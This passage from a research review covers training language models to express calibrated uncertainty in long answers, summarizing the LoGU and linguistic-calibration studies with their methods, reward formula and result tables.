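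Ten models then wrote long answers, with an explicit instruction to express uncertainty about anything they were unsure of. GPT-4 did best, expressing uncertainty about 6.0% of the facts it didn't know, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so for 1.0%. These models are old, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current systems.

The team also trained Llama-3-8B to express uncertainty, using short answers, long answers or a mixture. The version trained on long answers follows LoGU's method. The last column combines the first two, counting a fact as handled well if the model knew it and stated it correctly, or didn't know it and said so.

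| Training | Unknown facts flagged | Known facts stated correctly | All facts handled well |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 81.6% | 50.7% |
| Short answers | 13.4% | 73.7% | 50.5% |
| Mixture | 34.2% | 65.7% | 53.6% |
| Long answers | 40.7% | 57.6% | 51.1% |

The model flagged far more of the facts it didn't know, but it also stated fewer of the facts it did know, which offset almost all of the gain. For Mistral-7B, the overall figure rose more clearly, from 46.9% to 52.0% with long answers and 53.7% with the mixture. The test is somewhat harsh on hedging because it counts a fact as known if the model gets it right just once in five attempts, even though a model with only a 20% chance of being right has good reason to say it isn't sure.

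### Text that lets readers make calibrated forecasts

A statement of uncertainty that is either present or absent can't be calibrated in the usual sense, because it has no number to compare with how often the model is right. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, get around this by looking at the reader. Someone reads the model's text and later faces a related question, such as when the chemist received her doctorate. They spread their belief over the possible answers, say 60% on 1902 and 30% on 1904. The text is calibrated if forecasts based on it are calibrated. With f for the reader's forecast, x for the question, z for the text and y for the true answer, one version of the condition is

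P(y is the reader's top answer | f(x, z) gives that answer β) = β, for every β from 0 to 1.

This definition covers percentages, phrases such as "I'm fairly sure" and lists of alternatives, without requiring anyone to split the text into claims. It also has a practical justification. If printing a wrong year costs an editor 100 dollars, printing a year with a 60% chance of being right has an expected cost of 40 dollars. Such estimates are reliable on average only if the forecasts are calibrated.

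Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B in two steps. First, the model wrote several paragraphs on the same topic, and another language model merged them into one whose confidence statements reflected how often each claim appeared. SFT on these summaries taught the model to express, in a single answer, the agreement that would normally take many samples to measure. Reinforcement learning followed, with a small trained model standing in for the reader. The reward was

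reward = log f(y) − λ · |1 − Σ f(y′)|,

where f(y) is the probability the stand-in reader gives the true answer, and the second term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1.

One test prompt asked what Hiram Percy Maxim invented for guns, besides the car muffler. The right answer is the silencer. A version of the model trained only for factual accuracy wrote confidently that he invented the Maxim machine gun. A reader who believed it would give the silencer a probability of 0, making the log reward negative infinity. The calibrated model gave the Maxim gun 50%, the silencer 25% and the machine gun 25%, which earns log 0.25, or −1.39. This answer is better, but two of its three alternatives overlap because the Maxim gun is a machine gun.

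Here are the main results. The simulated reader is a larger language model, and the trivia questions come from the dataset used in training.

| Test | Trained for facts: accuracy | ECE | Summaries only: accuracy | ECE | Both steps: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, simulated reader | 63.3% | 0.367 | 61.0% | 0.166 | 64.7% | 0.108 |
| Trivia, human readers | 59.6% | 0.404 | 57.4% | 0.163 | 60.1% | 0.116 |
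| Biomedical questions, simulated reader | 38.0% | 0.620 | 38.5% | 0.389 | 38.9% | 0.342 |
| Biographies, per claim | 39.9% | 0.601 | 44.5% | 0.301 | 46.8% | 0.266 |

For the model trained only for facts, ECE and accuracy add up to almost exactly 1 in every row. It stated everything as certain, so its ECE equals its error rate, and almost any hedging would have been better calibrated. The improvement from the first step to the second is more impressive because both versions expressed uncertainty. Calibration was much worse outside trivia, with an average error of 27 percentage points on biographies. Part of the rise in accuracy on biographies probably came from vaguer claims, which Band and colleagues acknowledge are easier to get right.

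As with LoVeC, all of this happened without a reasoning trace.

### Whether readers can use the confidence

The human results in the table are the best evidence here that people can use confidence statements in a long text. The human readers' forecasts were about as well calibrated as the simulated reader's. But Band and colleagues told readers to ignore anything they already knew about the answer, and many of the statements were plain percentages, so the test mainly shows that people can find the right number and report it. Someone reading at their own pace might skip the numbers, or trust a fluent paragraph more than its percentages justify.

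In the LoGU study, Yang and colleagues had people rate answers for helpfulness and fluency. Answers from a model trained with a 20% limit on flagged claims were rated most helpful. Raising the limit to 60% made the answers less helpful and less fluent. The raters said a moderate number of flags was useful because they could see what important information the model lacked, such as a birth date. Readers can't learn this from an answer that silently omits the date, which is a disadvantage of CAG's approach even where its F1 is higher.

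But ratings don't show whether people make better decisions, and neither study compared omission, hedging and numbers on the same material. A better test would give people three versions of one biography, let them look things up at a small cost, and count the errors they still believed at the end.
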